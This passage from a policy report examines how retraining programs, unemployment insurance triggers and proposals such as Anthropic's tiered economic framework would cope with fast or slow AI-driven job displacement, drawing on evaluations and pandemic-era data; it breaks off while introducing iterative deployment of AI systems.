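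Their earlier working paper, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (2020), found the same age pattern in training. Recent technologies that favored cognitive work increased training strongly among younger generations and weakly among older ones. In an extension of the later model, Adão and colleagues show that adjustment is faster when some older workers can choose their skills again after the technology arrives. This supports retraining in theory, but the extension assumes that retraining works.

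### Losing a job when many others do

This evidence does not measure how much an individual loses when an established job disappears. American employers laid off about 9 million people per quarter in 2011, and many of them, perhaps most, suffered no great financial loss. The serious losses fall mainly on people who had been with one employer for years. An influential 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that these workers' earnings fall a long way and stay low for a long time, and later research has confirmed this.

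*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) measured these losses with Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It looked at men aged 50 or younger who had worked for an employer for at least three years and left during a mass layoff. A mass layoff was defined as an employer with at least 50 workers shrinking by 30 percent or more within two years, without soon growing back. This definition leaves out temporary layoffs and most people who quit or were dismissed individually.

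The researchers added up the earnings these men lost over the next 20 years. They discounted later losses by 5 percent a year, so a dollar lost after ten years counts as about 61 cents. In an average year, losing a job in this way reduced the value of a man's future earnings by 12 percent. NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, a summary of the study, gives the average loss as $77,557 in 2000 dollars.

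The size of the loss depended heavily on the unemployment rate at the time. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 percent. Spread evenly over the 20 years, these losses equal roughly 11 percent and 22 percent of former pay each year. Davis and von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs in recessions had lower earnings throughout the years that followed, so the larger loss was not only due to a longer search for the first new job.

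This is the most direct evidence that each displaced worker loses more when many people lose their jobs at once. Among the men in the group that Davis and von Wachter studied, 1.9 percent lost their jobs in mass layoffs in 1980 and 5.0 percent did in 1983. The yearly rates from 1980 to 1985 add up to more than 20 percent. The number of displaced workers and the amount each one lost rose together, so the total harm grew faster than the number of people affected. If the number of displaced workers doubles and each loses twice as much, the total loss is four times as large.

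Policymakers who rely on experience from normal years would therefore underestimate the harm from a rapid wave of automation, even if they correctly forecast the number of lost jobs. The harm would also go beyond lost wages, since research links displacement to worse health and higher mortality among workers and lower educational achievement among their children.

Recessions are an imperfect stand-in for such a wave, however. Unemployment is high in a recession both because people and firms are spending less and because many applicants are competing for each job, and the comparison does not separate the two. Automation could displace many people while profits and spending continued to grow, in which case other employers might hire more readily than they did in 1983. The workers and firms involved in layoffs may also differ between good years and bad ones. But employers have cut many routine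 jobs during recessions, so some of the losses from automation may well come when displaced workers lose the most.

Economists do not fully understand why displaced workers' earnings fall so much. In standard models of unemployment, workers and employers search for each other, and losing a job reduces future earnings only slightly because the worker eventually finds a similar one. According to *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, the best model that Davis and von Wachter tested predicted a loss of 2.4 percent of future earnings in expansions and 2.7 percent in recessions. The measured losses were 11.0 and 18.6 percent. One proposed explanation, which studies of job advertisements support, is that employers raise their standards for skilled jobs when unemployment is high, so displaced workers have to settle for less skilled ones. If that explanation is right, a surge of applicants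 could have a similar effect even without a recession, though this is speculative.

### If AI reaches many cognitive jobs at once

After each of these shocks, large parts of the economy still needed workers. Telephone operators were about 2 percent of employed women in 1920, and offices were hiring. Robots mostly affected manufacturing. Computers replaced some clerical tasks but increased the demand for many cognitive occupations. No technology has reduced the demand for most cognitive occupations within a few years, so no one has measured how long workers would take to adjust to such a change. Young women could become secretaries after 1920 because the dial telephone did not automate secretarial work. A technology that could do both jobs would leave workers with fewer alternatives.

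AI might also make adjustment faster than in the past. It could teach people new skills more cheaply, guide beginners through unfamiliar work, or match applicants with vacancies they would not have found themselves. In terms of Adão and colleagues' model, older workers could then change jobs about as easily as older workers moved into manufacturing after 1900. The researchers leave open which of the two transitions AI will resemble. The answer may differ between occupations, and it depends on whether there are growing lines of work for people to move into.

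The model contains a single innovation, after which young people can see which skills will pay and spend a career using them. If AI instead changed the most valuable skills every few years, someone who had just finished training could soon, like the operators over 25, have experience in a job that employers no longer needed.

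## Retraining and job placement

When workers' skills no longer fit the available jobs, governments usually offer retraining. They pay for courses in growing occupations, and counselors help graduates find jobs. Retraining succeeds only if the new occupation is still hiring when the course ends and lasts long enough afterward to make up for the cost of the course and the wages the worker gave up to take it.

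### What each step takes for granted

In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, Jacobs follows an invented worker named Tony through the American retraining system. Tony loses his job at an Ohio auto parts plant that has brought in robots. After a long search for work, he goes to an American Job Center, one of the local offices that run federal employment services. The staff confirm that he counts as a displaced worker and test his reading and math. A counselor looks at labor market data and suggests another skilled trade, or a new field such as medical assistance. Tony takes a community college course, keeps meeting his counselor and ends up in a secure job, though Jacobs says such successes are rare.

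Before Tony can enroll, officials have to recognize that his old job is not coming back. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) shows how much that decision depended on politics under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Officials approved none of the 26 applications in the program's first six years. They approved 81 percent in 1980, but less than 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line.

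It may be even harder to show that AI caused a layoff. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* compares two studies from 2025. One used payroll records and found that young workers' employment fell more in occupations with more exposure to AI. The other used a smaller public survey and found that unemployment rose less in the exposed occupations. Officials listing the declining occupations that year could have produced quite different lists depending on which study they used.

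Workers can enroll in retraining only if they can afford to stop earning. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, argues that families without savings may not risk leaving a job for a course, even if the government pays them to attend. Workers who expect to be laid off may therefore wait until it happens before they start to train.

Choosing a new occupation requires a forecast, because Tony will need a job opening when he graduates and the counselor's data describe the recent past. Program organizers often have trouble anticipating demand, according to Jacobs, and workers often move from one occupation vulnerable to automation into another.

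Retraining workers for an occupation that will later decline can still work if the decline is slow. The first large federal retraining program taught 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972. It typically trained women for clerical work, much of which computers later automated. But a woman who learned to type in 1965 could have worked in an office for many years before computers took over that work.

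The course depends on employers still wanting the skills it teaches when it ends, and placement depends on them having vacancies and few other applicants. In a town like Tony's, a handful of employers may offer most of the good jobs, so he would be competing with his former coworkers for those jobs.

### The large American trials

In the 2023 figures that Jacobs cites, about 70 percent of participants in the main federal training program had a job six months after leaving, and about 70 percent had one after a year. These figures do not show that the program helped, because many participants would have found work anyway. People who sign up for training may also be more determined than those who don't. A randomized trial avoids both problems by offering the program to some applicants by lottery and comparing them with the rest.

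The first national trial of this kind tested the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a 1982 law under which local organizations trained mostly poor people. The trial ran from 1987 to 1992 and had more than 20,000 participants. Jacobs reports that it found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. The original evaluators, however, reported modest earnings gains for adults but none for young people. Much of the training covered remedial reading, punctuality and résumé writing, so the trial is weak evidence about retraining an experienced accountant.

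The next trial came closer to the programs that a displaced worker would use today. In 2008 the Department of Labor launched what it called a "Gold Standard" evaluation of programs under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which had replaced the JTPA. Researchers chose 28 local areas at random and assigned over 34,000 job seekers to three groups, according to Rotz, Fortson and colleagues (2018), in *Impacts of Training and Intensive Services*. For the first 15 months, the groups had access to different services:

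| Services that the program offered | Share who enrolled in any training within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Basic help, counseling and funded training | 50 percent |
| Basic help and counseling | 41 percent |
| Basic help only | 34 percent |

The offer of funded training did not raise earnings or employment over the 30 months. But the evidence is inconclusive, because many people without the offer paid for a course themselves or found other funding. Only 9 more people in every 100 trained in the group with the offer than in the group without it. If training raised a person's earnings by $5,000 a year, average earnings in the two groups would differ by $450 a year, which is easy to miss.

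The trial gives clearer evidence on the choice of occupation. Only 41 percent of the people in the first group who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it. Unemployment was high at the time, though falling, and no technology was eliminating the target jobs while people trained for them. The share would probably be lower in a faster-changing economy.

Counseling did better than training. People who could see a counselor earned about $7,100, or 20 percent, more over 30 months than those who received only basic help, according to surveys. In government employment records, the gain was $3,300, or 7 percent, over three years. Yet the counseling group received an average of only 27 more minutes of individual help. Counseling is therefore quick enough to be useful even when jobs are changing fast, provided there are vacancies to fill. In a slump, though, a counselor may only help one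 job seeker get a vacancy that another would have filled.

### Benefits that take years to appear

Most evaluations from outside the United States are more favorable. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber 2015) collected 857 estimates from 207 studies of training, job search help and subsidized employment. Only 57 of the estimates came from the United States, compared with 253 from Germany. In studies that measured employment, programs typically raised the share of participants with a job by 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year after the program ended, 3 to 5 points in the second year, and 5 to 12 points after that. For comparison, the employment rate was about 10 points higher for American men with a two-year college degree than for those who had only finished high school.

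The gains grew over time mainly in programs that taught skills or placed people in subsidized private jobs. Job search help tended to have about the same effect in the short and long run. Training therefore looks better the longer researchers follow the trainees, and some American studies may have found discouraging results because they stopped too early. But trainees need the new occupation to last for years if the benefit takes years to appear. If the occupation shrinks two years after they graduate, they have paid the full cost of training and missed the period when it usually helps most.

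Card and colleagues also found larger effects in recessions, especially short ones. A likely reason is that people train while jobs are scarce and graduate as employers start hiring again. Training during a long decline in demand for workers would not have that advantage. Effects were smaller for older workers, who often lose the most when they are laid off.

These estimates compare participants with similar people who did not take part. If a graduate gets a job that an untrained applicant would otherwise have had, the job counts as a gain from the program, even though no more people are working. This matters little when a program is small, but it could matter a great deal if millions of people retrained at once.

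### Who Trade Adjustment Assistance helped

Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance reached opposite conclusions, partly because they followed workers for different lengths of time. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years, the participants had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings, and were slightly ahead on some measures. But they had lost so much income during training that the researchers estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. The researchers acknowledged that four years might be too short a follow-up, that the Great Recession may have distorted the results, and that the two groups may have differed in unobserved ways.

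The economist Benjamin Hyman got around that last problem in 2018. Some government investigators approved far more petitions than others did, even within the same industry, so whether a worker got into the program was partly luck. Using 20 years of census data, Hyman found that workers who retrained through the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training. Leibenluft, who reviews both studies, sees the more sophisticated research as evidence that this kind of program can work.

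Hyman's figures give a rough idea of how long a new job has to last. If the gain were an even $5,000 a year, a worker would need two years to recover the $10,000. With a two-year course, the new occupation would have to last about four years after the worker chose it, and longer to repay the government's spending. The gains in Hyman's data were largest early on, which would shorten that time somewhat. They faded only in states where training was short.

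The program reached too few people, however well it worked for participants. The United States may have lost as many as two million jobs to imports from China in the early and mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft blames complicated eligibility rules, unstable funding and officials who worked harder to keep out ineligible workers than to enroll eligible ones.

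### Why programs with ties to employers do better

The best results in the United States come from sectoral programs, which train people for particular jobs in one industry and work closely with employers who hire for those jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2020) reviews four randomized evaluations with a total of 6,465 participants. Earnings rose by 14 to 39 percent in the year or so after training.

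Involving employers makes it easier to choose an occupation to train for. Under the ordinary federal system, a trainee with a voucher must choose among some 75,000 courses from about 7,000 providers, and the websites give little information for comparing them. A sectoral program asks local employers what they need and designs its course accordingly, so it has better information about upcoming vacancies. Its staff also know which employers to call when a trainee graduates.

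Katz and colleagues examined one of the four evaluations, WorkAdvance, in more detail. Two years after the lottery, people with access to the program were more than twice as likely as the others to work in the industry it targeted. The gain in earnings came mostly from better-paid jobs, and less from a higher chance of having a job. The researchers think certificates and introductions helped people without the usual background get past barriers to hiring. They also argue that employers provide too little training in widely useful skills because rivals can hire the trained workers away.

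WorkAdvance shows how hard it is to copy a good program. It tested the same design at four organizations in a randomized trial of 2,564 low-income adults. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of the WorkAdvance study* reports that after six to eight years, only one organization, Per Scholas in New York, had produced a statistically significant gain in annual earnings. Per Scholas already had long experience with sectoral training, while two of the others had essentially built new programs for the study.

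Per Scholas offers a 15-week course in information technology that costs about $8,000 per participant in 2025 dollars. Participants earned 14 to 15 percent more than the comparison group in the seventh and eighth years. In the next two years the difference was 5 to 6 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. These figures come from Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). Arnold Ventures also paid for the long-term follow-ups.

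Selection is another obstacle to expansion. Per Scholas looked for applicants who could finish the course and succeed in the field, but who were not so well qualified that they could easily find a job without it. The lottery took place after this screening, so the screening did not bias the comparison, but the results apply to people who would pass it and who wanted to enter the field. Participants were 31 years old on average, and most were out of work. A program that had to accept every displaced worker would include many older people who had earned more in their previous careers and did not want to start again in computer support.

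The supply of good jobs also limits how far sectoral training programs can grow. A few hundred extra technicians make little difference in New York, but tens of thousands would compete with one another and push down pay. Jacobs similarly argues that sectoral programs may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

Close ties to employers don't protect a program from changes the employers haven't foreseen. The Per Scholas course prepared people for jobs such as help desk technician. Jacobs expects AI to threaten jobs first where people work almost entirely on a computer and where some human error is already common, which seems to describe at least part of help desk work. So the sectoral program with the strongest evidence may be training people for an occupation that AI threatens early.

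### The queue for training

A retraining system can also fail simply because too many people need it at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI displaces ten million workers, that all of them want to retrain, and that programs can train one million people a year. The outcome depends on how quickly the job losses arrive:

| | Losses over 20 years | Losses over 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced each year | 500,000 | 5 million |
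| Training places needed each year to keep up | 500,000 | 5 million |
| Workers still waiting when the losses end | None | 8 million |
| Further years to clear the queue | None | 8 |

More generally, if N workers lose their jobs over T years and programs can train c workers a year, N − cT workers are still waiting at the end of that period, if that number is positive. In the two-year case, the last workers to lose their jobs would wait eight years for a place, and the average wait would be four years. Both cases involve the same number of workers, the same courses and the same total spending on training.

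The example is too pessimistic in one way, since many displaced workers find a job without help, retire or choose not to retrain. If only four million of the ten million wanted to train, two million would still be waiting after two years, and programs could train them in another two.

However, it overstates capacity. The two main federal programs for adults issue about 200,000 training vouchers a year, according to Jacobs. At that rate, issuing vouchers to ten million people would take 50 years, and even in the 20-year case, six million would still be waiting.

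Congress could pay for more places. A million at the price of the Per Scholas course would cost about $8 billion a year, roughly a third of what the government spends on Pell Grants for college students. Finding good instructors and building relationships with employers would take longer, as the results at the newer WorkAdvance sites suggest. The government has not always provided the money in time. In 2012, when unemployment averaged about 8 percent, funding for the WIA programs was at its lowest in more than a decade. Many areas in the Gold Standard evaluation ran out of training money.

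### Pace in current proposals

Retraining remains central to American plans for AI and work. The federal AI Action Plan of 2025 includes rapid retraining for workers whom AI displaces, and the Trump administration has a broader workforce plan, America's Talent Strategy. The International Youth Foundation's *Meeting the AI Workforce Challenge* (2025) calls such measures a strong foundation but argues that the scale and pace of disruption demand more investment. The administration has also proposed to merge the federal training programs into a single fund called Make America Skilled Again. Jacobs expects the merger to shift money toward apprenticeships and possibly reduce total funding.

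Several research groups' proposals treat the pace of job loss as unknown. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about pace and size is no excuse for inaction. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, also from 2026, expects uneven effects and favors targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones. In *AI Disruption Plan*, Horwitz and Moller (2026) expect AI to transform the economy faster than any technology since electricity, but consider the effect on jobs much less clear. Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* objects that most existing workforce programs were designed for temporary downturns rather than lasting structural change.

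Some proposals are designed to make retraining depend less on forecasts. Leibenluft, writing for Equitable Growth in March 2026, would offer help when a worker's risk of displacement becomes high, before any layoff. Workers in designated high-risk occupations would qualify automatically if they lost their jobs, and eligibility would expand as displacement rose. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring an automation assistance program that could grow with the number of people affected. A 2026 Brookings report combines support for workers with "brakes", rules that would slow automation to allow more time.

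These ideas address the right problem because they would shorten the response lag or give workers more time. But backers of a training plan can reasonably be expected to do more than admit that the pace is uncertain. From the number of places and the typical time from layoff to new job, they can work out how fast job losses could rise before the plan fell behind. A plan for 500,000 places a year, for instance, could handle the 20-year case in the table but would fall far short in the two-year case. Such figures would let legislators see whether a plan they were funding would protect workers in a fast transition or only in a slow one.

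### The case for retraining

If AI displaces workers at about the pace of past technologies, good training is probably worth its cost. A course like the one at Per Scholas costs $8,000, and its participants earned about $42,000 more over ten years, so training could recoup its cost even if AI automates the new occupation after eight years. Retraining also suits a shock that affects only some occupations, because graduates can move into the others.

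Retraining courses vary widely in quality, so the poor record of large public programs doesn't show that all retraining fails. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends several routes to new skills at once instead of one large program, along with stronger unemployment insurance. Leibenluft suggests that wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when a new job pays less, may work better for older workers than another course.

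An AI tutor that adapts to each learner might also cover the same material in less time and reach people who live far from a college. Training programs have plenty of room to experiment, since almost 80 percent of federally funded training takes place fully in person and only 7 percent fully online. But new technology has often disappointed in education, and Jacobs notes that early online courses did little more than copy classroom material.

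Suppose AI tutoring halved the length of every course, and the same programs could train two million people a year instead of one million. In the two-year example, six million people would still be waiting when the job losses ended, but programs could clear the queue in three more years instead of eight.

The improvement for each worker would be smaller, because tutoring shortens only one step. In the Gold Standard evaluation, a typical trainee started a course about three months after qualifying for services and finished it about five months later. Halving the course would reduce those eight months to five and a half. The trainee would still have to look for a job afterward, and would still face the risk that an AI able to teach the new occupation that well could soon do much of the work.

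## Income support that starts when unemployment rises

Displaced workers need an income while they wait for a training place or look for a job. In the United States, that income comes mainly from unemployment insurance, which states run under federal rules and fund mostly through taxes on employers. Unlike retraining, unemployment insurance doesn't require anyone to predict which occupations will grow. But states take time to check and pay claims, and most extra help for a severe slump starts only after unemployment passes a set level, called a trigger, or after Congress passes a law.

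### From the first claim to the last payment

A laid-off worker goes through the system in this order:

1. The worker files a claim with the state.
2. The state checks the worker's past earnings and asks the former employer why the job ended.
3. The state starts weekly payments, typically worth about half of former pay.
4. The payments run out, after 26 weeks in most states.
5. If unemployment in the state is high enough, a program called Extended Benefits, which Congress created in 1970, pays for another 13 or 20 weeks.

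The first three steps begin when a worker is laid off, so they don't depend on anyone noticing a national trend. Only the last step needs a trigger, and the 26 weeks of regular benefits give the government about six months before the first workers run out of benefits. Some states allow much less time. Benefits can end after as few as twelve weeks, according to the Century Foundation's *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing. Trump Is Doing the Opposite*.

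### When Extended Benefits start and stop

The standard trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the number of people receiving regular benefits divided by the number of workers the program covers. According to the Hawaii Department of Labor, a state must pay Extended Benefits if this rate, averaged over 13 weeks, is at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of its average for the same weeks in the two previous years. States can also adopt a trigger based on the total unemployment rate (People's Policy Project, *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers*, 2021). That rate comes from a survey and includes people who receive no benefits. The survey asks about one week each month, its results come out about three weeks later, and the trigger uses a three-month average.

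Averaging prevents one bad week from starting the program, but it adds delay. When a rate rises steadily, its 13-week average equals the weekly rate from six weeks earlier. The delay is shorter when the rate jumps suddenly. After the mass layoffs of March 2020, Extended Benefits began in Alaska on May 3 and in Arizona on June 14.

The comparison with previous years works well in a recession, when unemployment rises quickly and then falls, but poorly when the rise is slow and lasting. Suppose a state's insured rate is 4.8 percent one year, 5.2 percent the next and 5.6 percent the year after. The third year's rate is only 112 percent of the average of the first two, so the state fails the standard test even though unemployment has risen for two years. A state whose insured rate stayed at 5.8 percent for three years would fail too. Gradual job losses to AI could therefore leave workers without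 an extension they would have received if the losses had been sudden.

Extended Benefits can also stop too early. People who use up their regular benefits and move to an extension program no longer count in the insured rate. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* points out that the rate can then fall even if just as many people are claiming benefits. This probably contributed to the early end of Extended Benefits in Arizona on December 12, 2020. The state's insured rate fell from 6.6 percent in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-41* (2020), from late October, to 4.2 percent in the department's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-49* (2020), from late December. Total unemployment fell only from 7.8 to 7.4 percent.

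### The pandemic as a test of speed

The United States lost 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, according to CBPP's *Historic Unemployment Programs Provided Vital Support to Workers and the Economy*. Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief law that created three temporary programs, at the end of March, as new unemployment claims were reaching their peak of more than 6 million a week.

| What the program paid for | Days from the law to first payments |
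|---|---|
| An extra $600 a week for people on benefits | 25 |
| Benefits for the self-employed and others outside the regular system | 38 |
| More weeks of benefits for people who had used up theirs | 50 |

The first two delays come from Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19*, and the third from Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021), which reports on a federal audit. This was fast by government standards, since states usually get two years to comply with a new policy. The Hamilton Project's *Incomes have crashed. How much has unemployment insurance helped?* (2020) estimated that unemployment insurance replaced little of the income people lost in March but roughly half the wages they lost in April.

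Many people waited far longer than the first recipients. Ganong and colleagues cite an estimate that states had paid only 47 percent of the year's initial claims by the end of April and 56 percent by the end of August. According to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), the share of first regular payments that arrived within 21 days fell from 97 percent in March 2020 to 52 percent in June. In Georgia, the state audit *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response* counted about 37,400 first payments that came more than 120 days after the worker became eligible. Workers who waited a month longer cut their spending by 10 percentage points more.

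The delays also outlasted the surge in claims. Of the people who received a first regular payment in February 2022, 18 percent had waited more than ten weeks, compared with less than 1 percent in March 2020.

Old software was one of the main causes. At the end of 2021, 32 of the 53 states and territories still used outdated systems for benefits, taxes or both, many dating from the 1970s and 1980s. The federal auditors found that states with modern systems had set up the new programs "significantly faster". The software also limited what Congress could do. Most states could not base each worker's supplement on former pay, so everyone received the same $600, and the typical recipient got 145 percent of what the lost job had paid.

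To pay faster, states also dropped some of their checks on claims. GAO reports that estimated improper payments rose from $8.0 billion (9.2 percent of payments) in fiscal year 2020 to $78.1 billion (18.9 percent) in 2021. Many of these were errors rather than fraud, although identity theft increased. Ganong and colleagues argue that states with better technology could pay faster without making more mistakes.

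The temporary programs had end dates, so workers had to wait for Congress again. Congress renewed the programs late in December 2020, and states then had to restart them. By January 30, 2021, eleven states had not confirmed that they were paying the self-employed, and thirteen had not confirmed that they were paying for the extra weeks, according to The Century Foundation's *Tardy Stimulus Action Causes Pandemic Unemployment Benefit Delays* (2021).

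Congress might act more slowly if AI were eliminating the jobs. In 2020 the cause was obvious and the layoffs reached every state within weeks, whereas legislators could argue for months about whether AI had caused a rise in unemployment. Many of the 2020 layoffs were also temporary. That summer, up to 70 percent of people who left unemployment benefits went back to their former employer, compared with 20 percent before the pandemic. Fewer of the workers who lost jobs to AI would have an old job to return to.

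### State systems since the pandemic

States have recovered only part of their former speed in paying unemployment benefits. They made 69.1 percent of first payments on time in fiscal year 2023, up from 61.2 percent the year before, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025). The department's standard is 87 percent.

Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to modernize the unemployment insurance system but later cut the amount in half. Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025) reported that the Labor Department canceled the grants it had given to states in May 2025. The administration said the money had gone to equity projects. Axios' *White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems* (2025) found that about 28 percent had, and that "equity" included paying eligible people on time. Wisconsin's governor, Evers (2026), complained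 to President Trump that the department had cut off funding meant to prevent fraud. In 2026 unemployment insurance was still on GAO's list of high-risk government programs.

Slow job losses would give states time to replace their software and hire staff, but past experience suggests they might not use it. Funding for state administration fell by about 21 percent between 2010 and 2019, even though many states had struggled to process claims during the preceding recession.

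### Anthropic's three tiers

In its *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, proposes a three-tier plan that expands as unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, help for workers in hard-hit industries, basic payments for people without benefits |
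| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support and new taxes to fund it, perhaps including a universal basic income |

Anthropic says it cannot confidently forecast AI capabilities even a few years ahead. It designed the proposals for capabilities that exist today or will arrive "within roughly the next year", which means AI systems up to about mid-2027. If unemployment reached the second tier, Anthropic would also support rules to manage the pace of displacement.

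The tiers depend on gradual change in another way. Anthropic expects each one to buy time for people to judge whether they need the next, which works only if unemployment stays in a tier long enough for them to do so. Governments would also have to work out whether the job losses were temporary or permanent, because Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a short shock could make a lasting one worse. A rise in unemployment of several percentage points in a few months would look much the same in either case.

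The capital accounts are an exception, because Anthropic wants them to start "before disruption is visible". The federal government already opens investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, let people withdraw money for retraining or moving, and allow the accounts to be funded with shares in AI companies. Starting early gives the money more time to grow. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years but about $1,160 in three.

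The accounts don't need a visible signal, but Anthropic acknowledges that they grow slowly and could not make up for permanent job losses that came soon. If AI were replacing workers quickly, shares in AI companies might rise faster, but a small deposit would still not replace a salary.

### How far unemployment overshoots a trigger

Suppose a government decides to start new payments when unemployment reaches 10 percent, and the response lag is five months. The lag could consist of a month for averaging, a month for the survey and its publication, a month for Congress to act and two months for states to start paying. If unemployment rises steadily, it will overshoot 10 percent by the monthly rise multiplied by the lag.

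| Monthly rise in unemployment | Unemployment when payments start | Trigger needed for payments to start at 10 percent | Time from 5 to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 11 percent | 9 percent | 25 months |
| 0.5 points | 12.5 percent | 7.5 percent | 10 months |
| 1 point | 15 percent | 5 percent | 5 months |

In the slowest case, unemployment rises at close to the pace of the recession that began in late 2007, and an overshoot of one point is probably tolerable. In the fastest case, the overshoot is five points, or more than 8 million people in today's American labor force. To have payments ready at 10 percent unemployment in that case, the government would have to start preparing at 5 percent, when Anthropic's plan still describes the headline figures as normal.

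The calculation applies to new supplements and programs. People who qualify for regular benefits can claim them immediately, whatever the unemployment rate, though a surge in claims would delay payment.

A government can reduce the overshoot by shortening the lag or lowering the trigger. If Congress passed the rules in advance and states could pay within a month, the lag would fall from five months to three, and the overshoot in the fastest case would fall to three points. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* proposes lengthening benefits once unemployment reaches 5 percent or 1.3 times its previous low. After a low of 3.5 percent, the trigger would be about 4.6 percent. This trigger would sometimes extend benefits in a mild downturn, but the extra cost would be modest because few people would use up their regular benefits and the extension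 would end automatically.

### Insuring the next wage

Unemployment benefits generally stop when a worker takes a new full-time job, even one that pays much less. Wage insurance covers part of the difference between the old and new wages for a limited time. If a worker went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one and the insurance covered half the gap, it would pay $10,000 a year. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) presents wage insurance as a way to help lower-income workers move quickly into new jobs.

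Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself, by reducing unemployment payments and increasing income tax revenue. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance needs no economic trigger, since it starts when a worker takes a lower-paid job. But it does nothing for people who can't find work, and if jobs were scarce, it might mostly affect who got them.

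Other proposals would create new insurance specifically for AI. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the costs of a new way to protect workers from disruption by AI. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* combines two programs. One would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other would guarantee an income if joblessness became widespread and lasting. Having both designs ready would save time, but officials running the first program would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Disputes over cause slowed help for workers who lost their jobs to trade.

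### The case for one strong, automatic system

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing unemployment insurance instead of creating new programs. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state and pays people regardless of what eliminated their jobs, so nobody has to forecast which occupations AI will affect. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but demand for radiologists has since grown, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to the wrong people. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favors a safety net for workers who lose a job for any reason.

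Income support that starts when unemployment rises is the best available answer to uncertainty about pace, as long as states can process the claims and workers eventually find new jobs. Long unemployment is a harder problem than rapid job loss. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well. One reader of The Argument's article objected that benefits last about half a year and require people to keep applying for jobs, which makes little sense if AI has taken the jobs. The reader added that even without the time limit and the application requirement, support would still depend on how a person's last job had ended, and that dropping that condition too would turn unemployment insurance into a universal basic income.

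Financing unemployment benefits would also become harder. In April 2021, twenty states and territories owed the federal government a total of $55.1 billion in loans they had taken to pay these benefits. States repay the loans largely through taxes on employers' payrolls, which would shrink if AI permanently reduced employment.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, oppose any expansion of the safety net. They argue that earlier programs did little for workers changing jobs and that new ones could leave millions idle. Ganong and colleagues found that the pandemic supplements discouraged work only slightly. They could not explain why the effect was so small but suspected conditions unique to the pandemic, so their finding is weak evidence of how generous benefits would affect work if they lasted for years.

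### People the unemployment rate does not count

The official unemployment rate counts people without a job only if they are looking for one or waiting to return from a temporary layoff. If 10 people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed and three of them give up looking, the rate falls from 10 percent to 7.2 percent although nobody has found work. A government using a 10 percent trigger could then end its support. The Economic Policy Institute's proposal guards against this by keeping extended benefits in place until the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job has also risen.

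Young people who are never hired can be missing from both unemployment measures. Those who stay in education or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Those who keep looking count in the total rate but not in the insured rate, because without a work history they cannot claim regular benefits. When an employer uses AI instead of filling entry-level vacancies, nobody is laid off, so there are no new claims.

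Anthropic recommends watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income as well as unemployment. Its second tier would also pay young people who had searched for work for some time without success. The pandemic program for people outside the regular system is a partial model because it accepted people without enough work history. But if employers stopped hiring beginners while keeping their existing staff, unemployment might stay well below 10 percent, and the payments to young people would never start.

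## Releasing AI systems in steps and learning from each release

Retraining and unemployment benefits reach people after a technology has already changed their jobs. The companies that build AI systems can act earlier, because they decide what to release, to whom and when. OpenAI and some of its rivals use that control to learn as they go. They release successive systems in steps and use what each release teaches to make the next one safer, a practice known as iterative deployment. The cycle has five steps:

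1. The developer tests a new system.
2. It releases the system, often to a small group first.
3. Staff watch how people use the system and how it behaves.
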